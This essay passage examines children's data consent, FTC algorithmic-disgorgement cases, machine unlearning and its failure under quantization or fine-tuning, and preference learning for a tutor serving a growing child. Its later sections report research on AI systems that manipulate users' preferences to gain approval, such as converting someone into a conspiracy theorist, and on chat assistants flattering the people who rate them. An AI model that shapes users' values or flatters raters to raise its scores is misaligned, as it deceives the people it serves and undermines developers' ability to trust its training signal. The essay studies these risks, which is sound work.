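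The ICO also considers disagreements between parent and child, which COPPA settles in the parent's favour. Suppose Felix is fourteen and wants to keep his recordings, but his father asks the company to delete them. If Felix is competent to make his own decisions about his data, the company should not accept his father's request without taking Felix's wishes into account. In a dispute between parent and child, it should consider how much the child understands and what is in the child's best interests.

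Customer-service staff at a reading app would probably struggle to work out a child's best interests, which even doctors and parents find difficult. They could often avoid having to do so by storing the recordings without using them until Felix is older, as Ruth's lab could with her films. The GDPR's term for this is "restriction of processing".

### Who decides at eight, fourteen and twenty

| Felix's age | United States (COPPA) | European Union (GDPR) | United Kingdom |
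|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | His father consents, reviews and deletes. | His father decides if the company relies on consent. If it relies on legitimate interests, the company decides, subject to the three-step test. | The same as in the EU. |
| 14 | Nobody has to consent to new data. The company may keep the old recordings within its retention limit, and his father's rights over them are unclear. | Felix decides about consent where the age limit is 13 or 14, and his father where it is 15 or 16. | Felix decides about consent. If he is competent, the company must consider his wishes before deleting at his father's request. |
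| 20 | The company decides, within its retention limit. Felix has no right under COPPA. | Felix can withdraw his father's consent or request erasure. If the company relies on legitimate interests, he can object. | The same as in the EU, and he can usually request erasure without involving his father. |

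## Removing a child's data from a trained model

In March 2022 an American court approved an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms it had derived from data about children who used its weight-loss app, Kurbo. According to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had never before obtained this remedy in a children's privacy case.

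WW marketed the app to children as young as eight. It recorded their names, birth dates and weight, what they ate and how active they were. The FTC (2022) alleged that the sign-up process encouraged young children to claim they were over thirteen. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were younger and kept their access. Some parents saw a notice about data collection only if they clicked a link buried among other links. WW also kept the children's information indefinitely unless a parent asked WW to delete it.

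WW agreed to pay $1.5 million and to delete the children's data unless their parents consented to WW keeping it. In future, it would have to delete a child's data within a year of the child last using the app. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) adds that WW had to destroy all models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from the children's data, and swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so. But the law firm notes that the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained a model on the data, so the order may not have led WW to destroy any models.

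WW allegedly collected children's data without properly telling their parents or obtaining their consent. If the parents had all given valid consent, a former user who objected at twenty would have gained nothing from this part of the order. A child who joined at eight in 2014 was about sixteen when the court approved the order, and her parents could still consent to WW keeping her records without asking her.

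### Later cases about children's data

The FTC used the remedy again in 2023 against Edmodo, which ran online classrooms. The FTC (2023) alleged that Edmodo had used pupils' data for advertising, which a school can't authorise on parents' behalf. The proposed order required Edmodo to delete models developed from children's data collected without parental consent or school authorisation. It also included a $6 million penalty, suspended because Edmodo couldn't pay.

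A case against Amazon the same year was closer to that of Felix, who read aloud to an app at eight and now, at twenty, wants his recordings deleted. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely, used unlawfully retained recordings to improve the software, and failed to remove transcripts from all its databases when parents asked for deletion. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop using recordings covered by deletion requests to create or improve any data product. The FTC's summary of the order doesn't mention destroying the speech models that Amazon already had.

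More recent settlements have mostly been milder. In 2025 the app company Apitor was accused of letting a third party collect children's locations without parental consent. US Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) gave Apitor 60 days to delete its users' data unless it had notified parents and they had consented. If a parent didn't reply, Apitor had to delete the data, much as under the strict opt-in for biobanks. But the terms about data Apitor had already collected don't mention models.

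Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that Disney's $10 million children's privacy settlement didn't require the company to delete any data. They quote FTC commissioner Mark Meador, who called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures" and said that a remedy must solve the problem. However, the FTC hasn't abandoned data deletion. According to Melton, it proposed an order in December 2025 requiring Illuminate Education to delete children's data that the company didn't need.

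The largest recent case is unresolved. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026) describes a settlement over children's data but does not mention deleting data or models. A federal judge rejected the settlement a month later, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

A company can also delete a model without being ordered to. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, which trained face-recognition models on them. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 without requiring deletion. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, then deleted three million photos and any models trained on them. The case wasn't about children, but a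 similar delay would matter for them. By the time of the deletion, twelve years after the transfer, Clarifai had probably already gained most of the benefit of its 2014 models, and a child who was eight at the transfer would have been twenty.

### Five things withdrawal can mean

Suppose the reading company trained a speech-recognition model on recordings of 100,000 children, including Felix. If he withdraws, the company could do any of the following, roughly in order of cost:

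1. Delete his stored recordings. This is cheap, though the company must also find the backups and transcripts.
2. Exclude them from future training. The company needs a reliable list of what to leave out, since an engineer may still have an old copy of the dataset.
3. Block certain outputs. A filter could stop software from printing his full name or imitating his voice, but it would leave the model unchanged.
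4. Adjust the model to weaken the effect of his recordings, which is approximate unlearning.
5. Train a new model from scratch without him.

How far the company needs to go depends on what Felix objects to. If he is worried that strangers will hear his voice, deletion and a filter may be enough while the company runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has released the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. If he objects to having helped build the product at all, a filter is useless to him, and only retraining fully grants his wish.

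The company should work out which models it trained on Felix's recordings before it deletes them. Methods for removing data from a trained model also usually need that data, so the company should keep the recordings locked away for the short time it needs to deal with the models. If it bought its speech model from another firm, it may not be able to trace what that model was trained on. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* that companies often have no access to the data behind the models they use.

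### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developer had never used certain data. The obvious standard for comparison is retraining without Felix's data. But training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so training twice on the same data produces two slightly different models. Since there is no single model that the company would have had without Felix's data, we can instead ask that unlearning produce each possible model exactly as often as retraining would.

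Let D be all the recordings, S be Felix's, A be the training procedure and U be the unlearning procedure. D \ S means everything in D except S. Unlearning is exact if, for every set T of possible models:

Pr[U(A(D), D, S) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ T]

The left side is the probability that training on everyone's data and then unlearning Felix's gives a model in T, and the right side is the probability that training without his data does.

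Approximate unlearning allows a small difference, which researchers usually write with two numbers, ε and δ:

Pr[U(A(D), D, S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ T] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. ε limits the ratio between them, and δ adds a small fixed allowance. For example, if ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an outcome that retraining would produce 10% of the time must occur between about 9% and 11% of the time after unlearning. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

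A company that can prove such a bound can make Felix a meaningful promise. But the proofs work best for fairly simple models. With large neural networks, developers more often adjust the model and then test it. They commonly train it to do worse on the unwanted material while continuing to train it on other material to preserve its other abilities. If the model fails questions about the unwanted material, that is some evidence of removal, though another kind of test may still recover the material.

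### Training in shards

Exact unlearning is much cheaper if the developer plans for it before training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. For the reading company, it would work like this:

1. The company divides the children at random into ten groups, called shards, and puts all of Felix's recordings in one of them.
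2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the ten models share nothing.
3. Within each shard, it adds the recordings in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. When a child reads a word, the ten models vote on what it was.
5. When Felix withdraws, the company goes back to the copy it saved just before adding his slice, and trains that one model again from there without him.

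The other nine models were not trained on Felix's data, so the company does not need to retrain them. If his data was in the fourth of five slices, the company can also keep the remaining model's training on the first three.

Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA made unlearning 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers. On a harder image task, it was only 1.36 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy.

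The savings also shrink as more people withdraw. Suppose the ten shards are equal in size and each request is equally likely to fall in any of them. The chance that none of k requests falls in a given shard is 0.9^k, so the company must retrain an average share of 1 − 0.9^k of the shards. One request affects 10% of the shards, five affect about 41% on average, and twenty affect about 88%, which leaves little saving over retraining everything.

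These figures assume that the company collects requests and handles them together. If it retrained the whole shard after each request, five requests would cost half as much as retraining all ten models, and twenty would cost twice as much. Waiting a few months to combine requests is therefore much cheaper, but the company keeps using each person's data in the meantime.

SISA works better for speech recognition than for generating text or speech. A majority vote across ten models can decide whether a child said "badger", but it is harder to combine ten different paragraphs into one. Each model is also trained on only a tenth of the data, which is a serious handicap for large language models, and the company has to run all ten.

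### Sorting children by when they turn eighteen

Requests to remove childhood data may not be random, because many could come soon after people reach adulthood, especially if the company writes to them then. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that a developer who can predict who will ask for removal should arrange the data accordingly.

Suppose the company sorts people into ten shards by the year they turn eighteen, from 2031 to 2040. In 2031 it receives twenty requests. If they all come from people who turned eighteen that year, it has to retrain one shard, or 10% of the total, compared with an average of 88% under random sorting. If only sixteen do, and the other four are scattered at random among the remaining nine shards, it has to retrain about 4.4 shards on average, or 44%.

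This arrangement would also let the company take the first shard's model out of the vote in 2031 while it writes to the people whose recordings are in that shard, and then train a replacement on the recordings of those who agree. Pausing the model would require no retraining, and nobody's childhood recordings would influence the product after they turned eighteen unless they had said yes. The company would lose the data of everyone who didn't reply, which could be most of them. But it would lose much less than if it had trained a single model on all the children's recordings and had to withdraw the entire product while it waited.

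But grouping by age could make the models worse. If the company made all its recordings in the same year, one shard would contain only five-year-olds and another only twelve-year-olds, and a model trained on twelve-year-olds might vote wrongly when a five-year-old says "spaghetti". The company would also have to keep each child's year of birth. Some people would also send their requests late, like Felix, who only finds out about the recordings at twenty. For a model that many children use, it might be better to have several shards for each birth year, each with a mix of reading abilities.

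### What happens when researchers test unlearning

Most developers have not trained their large models in shards, so to remove a child's data they must either adjust the model or retrain it. Tests published in 2025 give good reason to doubt that adjusting a model removes the data.

*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight unlearning methods could make language models with seven billion parameters forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced how much of the text the models could repeat, or how well they answered questions about it. But only one avoided seriously revealing whether a text had been in the training data, and the methods often damaged the models' general abilities.

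The methods also worked poorly for large removals and successive requests. This is a particular problem for children's data, because a new group of people grows up every year.

If a speech model handles nearly every child well but fails strangely on Felix's recordings, someone who has those recordings could guess that the company had trained on them and then tried to remove their influence. A model trained without them would perform on Felix's speech as it does on that of any other child outside its training data.

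Supposedly removed material can also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of storing a model's parameters less precisely, as people often do to run large models on cheaper computers. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge remained. This rose to 83% when the researchers stored each parameter in four bits.

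Compression can undo unlearning, probably because unlearning methods that try not to harm the rest of the model change its parameters very little. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.48 and compression then rounds it to the nearest half, the result is 0.5 either way, and the compressed model is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to recover such material, which is to briefly train a model on loosely related public text after unlearning. After training on general information about Harry Potter, a model could again produce passages from the books word for word, though the new text didn't contain them.

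Both attacks require access to the weights. If the reading company keeps its model on its own servers, approximate unlearning may still make Felix's data harder for customers to extract. If it has released the weights, anyone can compress the model or train it further, and the company can't rely on the data staying hidden.

These experiments used books and news articles, and the results could differ for one boy's voice. Newer methods may also do better. But a company should at least try both attacks on its own model before it tells Felix that his data are gone.

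Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that people can't meaningfully withdraw consent after training unless the developer completely retrains the model. The 2025 tests support this. They also think that retraining may leave residual effects, which is wrong if the company starts from scratch without Felix's recordings. But if the company trained the new model on speech or text produced by the old one, as developers often do to save money, Felix's recordings could still influence the new model indirectly.

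### When one child's recordings matter

One child's data often changes a trained model very little. Suppose the average pitch of the 100,000 children's voices is 300 hertz and Felix's is 350. Without him, the average falls by about 0.0005 hertz, which nobody could hear. A speech model learns far more than an average, but much of what it learns from Felix's voice is also in thousands of other children's voices.

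It is different if Felix once told the app his full name and address. Other children's recordings don't help a model predict where Felix lives, so it can predict his address correctly only by memorising it. Someone might later be able to extract the address from a model that generates text, even though Felix's data has a negligible effect on the rest of its output.

Models are more likely to reproduce text and photographs that appear many times in their training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that language models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tried to recover 350,000 of the most frequently repeated pictures in Stable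 Diffusion's training data and got close copies of about a hundred.

A developer can therefore protect children quite well by removing names, addresses and duplicates before training, but Felix will find it hard to check whether anyone did. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested methods for telling whether a particular text was in a language model's training data, and found that in most settings the methods did barely better than guessing. This is reassuring about privacy, but it means Felix has to trust the company's records.

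A company might argue that it owes a person nothing if his childhood recordings had a negligible influence on the model. This is a reasonable answer to a worry about exposure but a bad answer to an objection about use, because the company could give it to every child. If all 100,000 children grew up and objected, the company could truthfully tell each of them that their recordings made almost no difference, and still keep a model built entirely from their voices.

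### What a company owes when it can't remove the data

If the company can't remove Felix's data from its current model at a reasonable cost, it should first tell him so. Saying "We have deleted your data" would mislead him if it had deleted only the recordings. It should also tell him which models it trained on the recordings, whether it has released any of the weights, and whether it has tested the models for memorised material.

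The company should also stop using the recordings and leave them out of its next model. Speech companies replace their models regularly, so if Felix waits for the next one, he can get the equivalent of full retraining at almost no extra cost. The company should give him a date, because otherwise it could keep the old model for ten years while promising a replacement. It should act sooner if the model can reproduce his voice or his address.

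Destroying the current model immediately would usually be an excessive response to one withdrawal after valid proxy consent. The company followed the law when Felix was eight, and other children may depend on the app. The Kurbo remedy makes more sense when a company never had permission, because otherwise the company could break the law, pay a fine and keep what it had built. Meador is right that a remedy should solve the problem, but the company's continued possession of the model is part of the problem in such cases.

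Money is a poor substitute for removal. Kurbo's $1.5 million was a civil penalty, which goes to the government, not the children. Even if the reading company had made $10 million from its speech model and split it all equally, each child would get $100. That might be a fair price for Felix's contribution, but it wouldn't help him if a stranger had extracted his address. In that case, compensation should depend on the harm, and a company that expects to pay it has a reason to remove addresses before training.

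Since removal is so unreliable, developers should have to meet a stricter test to train on children's data than to store it. They should be able to explain why recordings from adults, or from older teenagers who can consent for themselves, wouldn't be enough. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, cite evidence that adding more data often brings diminishing returns. A company that already has 100,000 children's recordings will probably struggle to show that it needs another 10,000.

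But Biega and Finck also warn that using less data can harm some groups more than others. Children speak differently from adults, so a speech model trained only on adults would probably work badly for them. A company could meet the stricter test by training on fewer children whose parents had specifically agreed, keeping the weights on its own servers, and recording which child's data went into which model. The company would then have a good chance of doing what Felix asks when he writes to it at twenty.

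## Learning preferences from a person who is still growing up

Felix wanted a company to stop using recordings of him as a child. Some systems keep serving the same person as she grows up, and what they learned about her at six can affect how they treat her at sixteen. Suppose a mother sets up a tutoring program for her six-year-old daughter, Hana, and it chooses Hana's lessons until she is twenty. Chat assistants that families already use raise the same problem.

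At first only Hana's mother gives the tutor feedback. She wants Hana to get into a selective school, so she rates arithmetic drills highly and drawing poorly. From about age nine, Hana picks some lessons herself and nearly always chooses making comics. At twenty she is studying illustration. She is glad she can do sums quickly, but thinks her mother was wrong to care so much about rankings and to treat drawing as a waste of time. Whose wishes should the tutor have followed?

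### How a system learns what someone wants

Preference learning often starts with comparisons. The tutor shows Hana's mother two lesson plans and asks which is better. After a few hundred answers, the developers fit a reward model, which gives every lesson a score r so that the lessons she prefers tend to score higher. In a common version, the chance that she prefers lesson A to lesson B depends on the difference between their scores:

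P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point more, the chance is about 73%, and if A scores two points more, it is about 88%. The developers then train the tutor to choose lessons that earn the highest total score, including lessons that nobody has rated.

This goes wrong if the tutor treats everyone who uses the account as one person. Suppose the mother prefers drills to comics in 80 of 100 comparisons, and Hana prefers comics in 80 of 100. In the combined data, drills and comics each win half the time, so the model gives them the same score, even though both people have strong preferences. If the mother answers 300 comparisons and Hana only 100, at the same rates, drills win 260 of 400, or 65%. The tutor then favours drills only because the mother answered more comparisons, which is a poor reason to put her preference ahead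 of Hana's.

Pooling answers from different years causes a similar problem, because a rating from when Hana was six counts as much as one from last week. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods fix preferences at the time developers collect the data, so the finished model follows a "static snapshot" while its users continue to change.

Developers can easily fix part of this by recording who gave each answer and at what age. They should also record what kind of answer it was. The mother's ratings are about what is good for Hana, whereas a ten-year-old who picks comics at five in the afternoon may just be tired. These records don't settle what the tutor should do when mother and daughter disagree, but they let developers see the disagreement.

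### One spare hour at age twelve

When Hana is twelve, the tutor has one spare hour a week to fill with either exam drills or comics. On a scale from 0 to 10, her mother rates drills 8 and comics 2, while Hana rates drills 3 and comics 9.

Under a fixed-age rule, the parent decides until the child reaches, say, sixteen. Hana gets drills every week until her sixteenth birthday, and then she gets comics. The rule is easy to understand and hard to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* gives several reasons for using age limits instead of testing each child's competence: testing would be a huge administrative task, people would have to agree on a procedure, and the tests might be biased against some groups or abused by whoever runs them. But a fixed age gives Hana no more say at fifteen than she had at six. *Children's Rights* also observes that different choices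 need different abilities, so it makes sense for children to acquire rights in stages.

Another rule moves weight from the parent to the child as her capacity grows. If M(x) is the mother's score for lesson x and H(x) is Hana's, the tutor could use:

R(x) = (1 − c) × M(x) + c × H(x)

Here c is Hana's capacity to make this decision, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as an adult). If c is 0.25, drills score 6.75 and comics 3.75, so she gets drills. At 0.5, both score 5.5. At 0.75, comics score 7.25 and drills 4.25, so she gets comics.

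British law has a similar principle for medical treatment. In the Gillick case, the House of Lords held that a parent's right "yields to the child's right to make his own decisions" once he understands enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of the idea. A child's view could get a set weight once she reaches a certain level of competence, or its weight could increase gradually, as it does in the formula.

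Measuring c is the hard part. According to the encyclopedia entry, a test of competence must not depend on whether the child chooses what adults think best for her. Otherwise the tutor could raise c whenever Hana picked drills and lower it whenever she picked comics, and she would have a say only when she agreed with her mother. The entry also distinguishes how complicated a choice is from how serious it is. Choosing five courses from a long menu is complicated but doesn't matter much, while choosing to have an operation may be simple but very serious. So Hana needs a different c for each kind of decision. It could be close to 1 for choosing a comic at seven, and still low for giving up maths at thirteen.

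The formula also treats a point on Hana's scale as equal to a point on her mother's. If Hana works out that more extreme scores count for more, she can give drills 0 and comics 10, and comics will win whenever c is above 0.375. The developers could rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, but they would lose information about how much each person cares.

Under the endorsement rule, the tutor should do whatever Hana will approve of when she is grown. If it could foresee her views at twenty, it would give her enough drills to make her quick at sums and spend the rest of the time on comics. This would be better than both her mother's plan and Hana's own plan at twelve. But the tutor can't foresee her views, and they depend partly on what it teaches her.

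Finally, the tutor could keep Hana's options open until she can choose for herself, in line with Feinberg's right to an open future. It would postpone whichever lesson she could more easily make up later. If she is about to fall so far behind in maths that she could never study engineering, she should get the drills. If she is comfortably ahead, another hour of drills would add few options, so she should find out whether she is good at comics.

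No upbringing can keep every option open, though, so the tutor needs some idea of how much maths and drawing is enough. Once Hana has enough of both, the open-options rule gives little guidance on how she should use her spare hour. It is more useful as a limit on the shifting-weight rule, to stop either mother or daughter from making a choice that Hana couldn't reverse.

### What later approval can justify

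The endorsement rule is attractive because it seems to give Hana the last word. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested something similar in 1972, when he described parents' interference as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that it was wise (quoted in Chwang, 2009, *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*).

Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) turned the suggestion into a theory. Carter held that interfering with someone for her own good is justified only if she consents. According to Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), Carter allowed the person to consent before or after the interference, or merely to be disposed to consent afterwards if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

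Carter saw that this would be too easy to abuse. Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, explains that later consent doesn't count if the interference caused it. The person who interferes may not brainwash the subject, distort her desires or beliefs, or withhold relevant information to win her approval. If Hana approves of the drills because she uses arithmetic to price her illustrations, that is a good sign. If she approves because the tutor spent years telling her that people who draw end up poor, Carter would disregard her approval.

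Critics deny that approval after the fact is consent. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that consent protects people by making certain acts wrong unless they agree first. They would have little protection if the wrongness of an act depended on whether they later approved. A victim's later approval doesn't turn a theft into borrowing. Gunderson thinks so-called subsequent consent is closer to forgiveness.

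Chwang replies that to consent is essentially not to mind, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or be compensated, and that people can do this before or after the event. This is different from being grateful. Suppose a prankster throws Chwang's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled inside. Chwang could be glad it happened and still want the prankster to pay for the bag. Hana could be glad she is good at arithmetic and still mind that the tutor made her cry over it. A survey that asked only whether she was happy with how things turned out would not show whether she minded how she was taught.

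Gunderson has the stronger argument about permission, because the approval a company expects from Hana at twenty doesn't entitle it to act when she is six. But somebody has to choose lessons for a six-year-old who can't consent to any of them, and they can reasonably consider her likely later view, just as they would consider her health.

Hana could also approve at twenty and object at thirty. Chwang admits that it is hard to say which opinion should count when someone keeps changing her mind, but points out that people also change their minds before an event, so prior consent has the same problem.

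Chwang's answer to brainwashing is less satisfying. We can give more weight to what an adult thought before she was brainwashed, but children who grow into their parents' beliefs have no earlier opinion to go back to. Chwang distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate ways of causing approval, since brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning and ordinary upbringing need not, but leaves the details "nebulous". It is therefore unclear whether a tutor that has taught Hana since she was six has shaped her approval legitimately.

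### Choices that change what a person values

Adults face a version of this problem too. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. Becoming a parent is a common example. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. Parenthood would leave less time for friends, which Pettigrew would dislike now but might not mind as a parent.

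Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea to nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards. But if the nudge leads to a transformative experience, she may approve only because the experience changed her values, as Pettigrew reports in a paper. Hana's tutor nudges her several times a day for fourteen years, so the worry is much greater in her case.

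Two examples in Pettigrew's book show how later feelings can mislead. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus that would probably give a child conceived now an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad that she had that child and not another. Her gladness will be real, but it is hardly a reason not to wait. Cheragh is wondering whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her standards will rise and she'll wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't write it, she'll wish she had. Hana could be in Cheragh's position if serious drawing lessons taught her to see how weak her comics were. Neither choice would then satisfy the endorsement rule, because she would regret whichever one she made.

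Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. He argues that the person should make decisions using her current beliefs about what is likely to happen and a weighted average of those selves' values.

Counting the child's ratings as well as the adult's gives some protection against manufactured approval. Suppose that at twelve Hana rates a life in mathematics at 3 and a life in illustration at 8. If the tutor steers her towards mathematics, by twenty she will rate that life at 9. If it lets her draw, she will still rate a life in illustration at 8. If only her ratings at twenty count, mathematics scores higher, by 9 to 8. If her ratings at both ages count equally, mathematics averages 6 and illustration 8. Mathematics scores higher only if the twelve-year-old's ratings get less than a sixth of the weight.

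The protection is weakest when Hana most needs it, because at six she has no opinion about careers to weigh against whoever the tutor shapes her into. The average also has no obvious place for her mother, who isn't one of Hana's selves. If her mother's ratings count, it must be because she is looking after Hana's interests, and they should count less as Hana becomes able to do that herself.

### A tutor that produces its own approval

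*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically. In the standard model of a system that learns by reward, the system acts, the world changes, and a fixed function scores the result. The paper adds the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. θ determines how she scores the system's actions, and those actions can change θ.

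The paper's simplest example is a man called Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each one at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0. Should the system show him any?

The system's best choice depends on which of Bob's preferences are used to score the outcome. If each moment is scored by his preferences at the time, showing him three conspiracy theories scores −100, +100 and +100, so the system does better by converting him. If only his final preferences count, converting him scores better even if the system has time for just one action. The system would leave him alone only if his original preferences were used.

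Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose who does the scoring. The table applies them to Hana's tutor.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hana's at each moment | The tutor gains by making her easier to please. |
| Final reward | Hana's at twenty, for all fourteen years | The tutor can ignore everything she wanted earlier if she approves at the end. |
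| Initial reward | Hana's at the start | The tutor holds her to wishes she has outgrown. |
| Natural shifts reward | Hana's as she would have developed without the tutor | The tutor can't help her develop better values than those. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hana's at each moment, but the tutor may not alter how her preferences develop | Teaching alters preferences, so the tutor may do very little. |
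| Myopic reward | Hana's now, with no thought for later | The tutor picks whatever she enjoys today. |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to pick the values. |
| ParetoUD | Every Hana she could become must find the tutor at least as good as no tutor | Often only doing nothing qualifies. |

The endorsement rule is the final-reward objective, which Carroll and colleagues say gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. Letting Hana's mother decide until a fixed age is closest to the privileged reward, with the mother's values treated as correct. Keeping options open resembles ParetoUD and has a milder form of the same fault. If one possible Hana loves competitions and another hates them, there may be no schedule that both would prefer to having no tutor.

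A system that sticks to someone's initial wishes can still have a reason to influence her. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet. A system designed to satisfy that ambition pushes him into poetry, and once he is a poet he hates it. The system keeps pushing because it still follows the wishes he had before he tried it. A tutor could do the same to a seven-year-old who said she wanted to be a chess champion.

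How far ahead a system plans also matters. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases with two possible states of mind. They prove that if the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead and counts each moment's score will always do best by changing her. Fourteen years is a long time to plan over. But a system that plans only one step ahead can also go wrong, by offering clickbait that people enjoy briefly and then resent. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

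These examples are tiny, and nobody has shown that a tutor would behave this way with a real child. Still, Carroll and colleagues point to known problems that fit the pattern. Developers commonly train chat assistants on people's judgements of answers they have already read, which resembles the final-reward objective, and the assistants sometimes flatter the person judging. The analysis also assumes that developers know exactly how a person's preferences will change. Real developers don't, so their task would be harder than the one analysed.

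Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that all influence is bad. Influence may be the whole purpose of an educational assistant, and people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A good teacher who gets a bored child to love geometry has changed the child's preferences, and few of us would object.

So how could anyone tell whether Hana's approval is worth much? One way is to compare her with children whose tutors had other aims. Suppose the company randomly gave a thousand children a tutor that favoured drills and another thousand a tutor that favoured drawing, and 85% of each group approved at twenty. Their approval would then give no reason to choose drills over drawing. It would still count against a third tutor that only 40% of its pupils approved of. (The young adults who grew up with their parents' posts about them, and were more accepting of such posts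 than others, are a real example of why the comparison matters.)

The developers can also keep Hana's later approval out of the tutor's training, so that training doesn't directly reward the tutor for producing it. They can still ask her at twenty and use her answer to check their work. This isn't completely safe, because developers will tend to keep the versions of the tutor that get good reviews, but it is much safer than rewarding the tutor for every satisfied adult.

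### Standards for a tutor

Perhaps preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, whoever holds them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They think preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that a single score hides values that can't be traded off against each other. Rational choice theory also doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. A mother who wants her daughter to learn and one who wants her daughter to feel worthless without top marks could both have consistent preferences.

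They propose that a system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. On this view, ratings are still useful but mean something different. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* explains it, someone who compares two answers is judging whether they are good of their kind, rather than revealing a general desire. When Hana's mother prefers one lesson, she may mean that it is a better arithmetic lesson for a six-year-old, and a teacher could tell her she is wrong.

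This helps a good deal with Hana. We don't need to know what she will want at twenty to say that a tutor should teach her correct arithmetic, tell her honestly how she is doing, and not make her afraid of disappointing it. These standards also rule out some of the worst ways of manufacturing approval, no matter who would be pleased with the result.

But standards leave many choices open. A tutor could meet every reasonable standard whether it spent Hana's spare hour on drills or on comics. To choose between them, it has to go back to what she and her mother want. And if everyone with a stake must agree on the standards, somebody has to speak for the six-year-olds and for the adults they will become. That will probably be their parents, so we are back to proxy consent, although parents who negotiate rules for all children may be less tempted to write their own ambitions into them.

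I would therefore be inclined to put the standards first and let preferences decide what is left, with Hana's counting for more each year.

### Using the records now or waiting

The tutor has to choose Hana's lessons while she is still a child, but the company could wait before using her records for other things. If it wants to train tutors for other children on her lesson records, it could do so now with her mother's permission, or ask Hana when she is eighteen.

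Let b be the benefit of using her records now, p the chance that she will later object, and h the harm to her if they have been used and she does object. Using the records now is worth b − ph on average. If the company waits, it can use them only if she agrees, which has a chance of 1 − p. By then they will be less useful, and δ is the share of the benefit that is left. So the company should use them now if:

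b − ph > δb(1 − p)

For example, if b is 1, p is 0.26 and δ is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.444, and using the records now is worth 1 − 0.26h. The two are equal when h is about 2.1, so the company should wait if the harm to someone who objects is more than about that many times the benefit of using one child's records.

These numbers are only illustrative. The 0.26 comes from the telephone survey of American patients, 26% of whom found it unacceptable to use childhood samples without the grown donor's explicit consent. They were thinking about blood samples, and might feel differently about records of their spelling mistakes. The 0.6 is made up, and nobody has a good way to measure h.

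The model also assumes that Hana will answer when the company writes to her. If half the grown users never reply and the company leaves their records out, waiting is worth only 0.222, and the harm would have to exceed about 3.0 to justify waiting. Keeping in touch with people is therefore more valuable than it looks.

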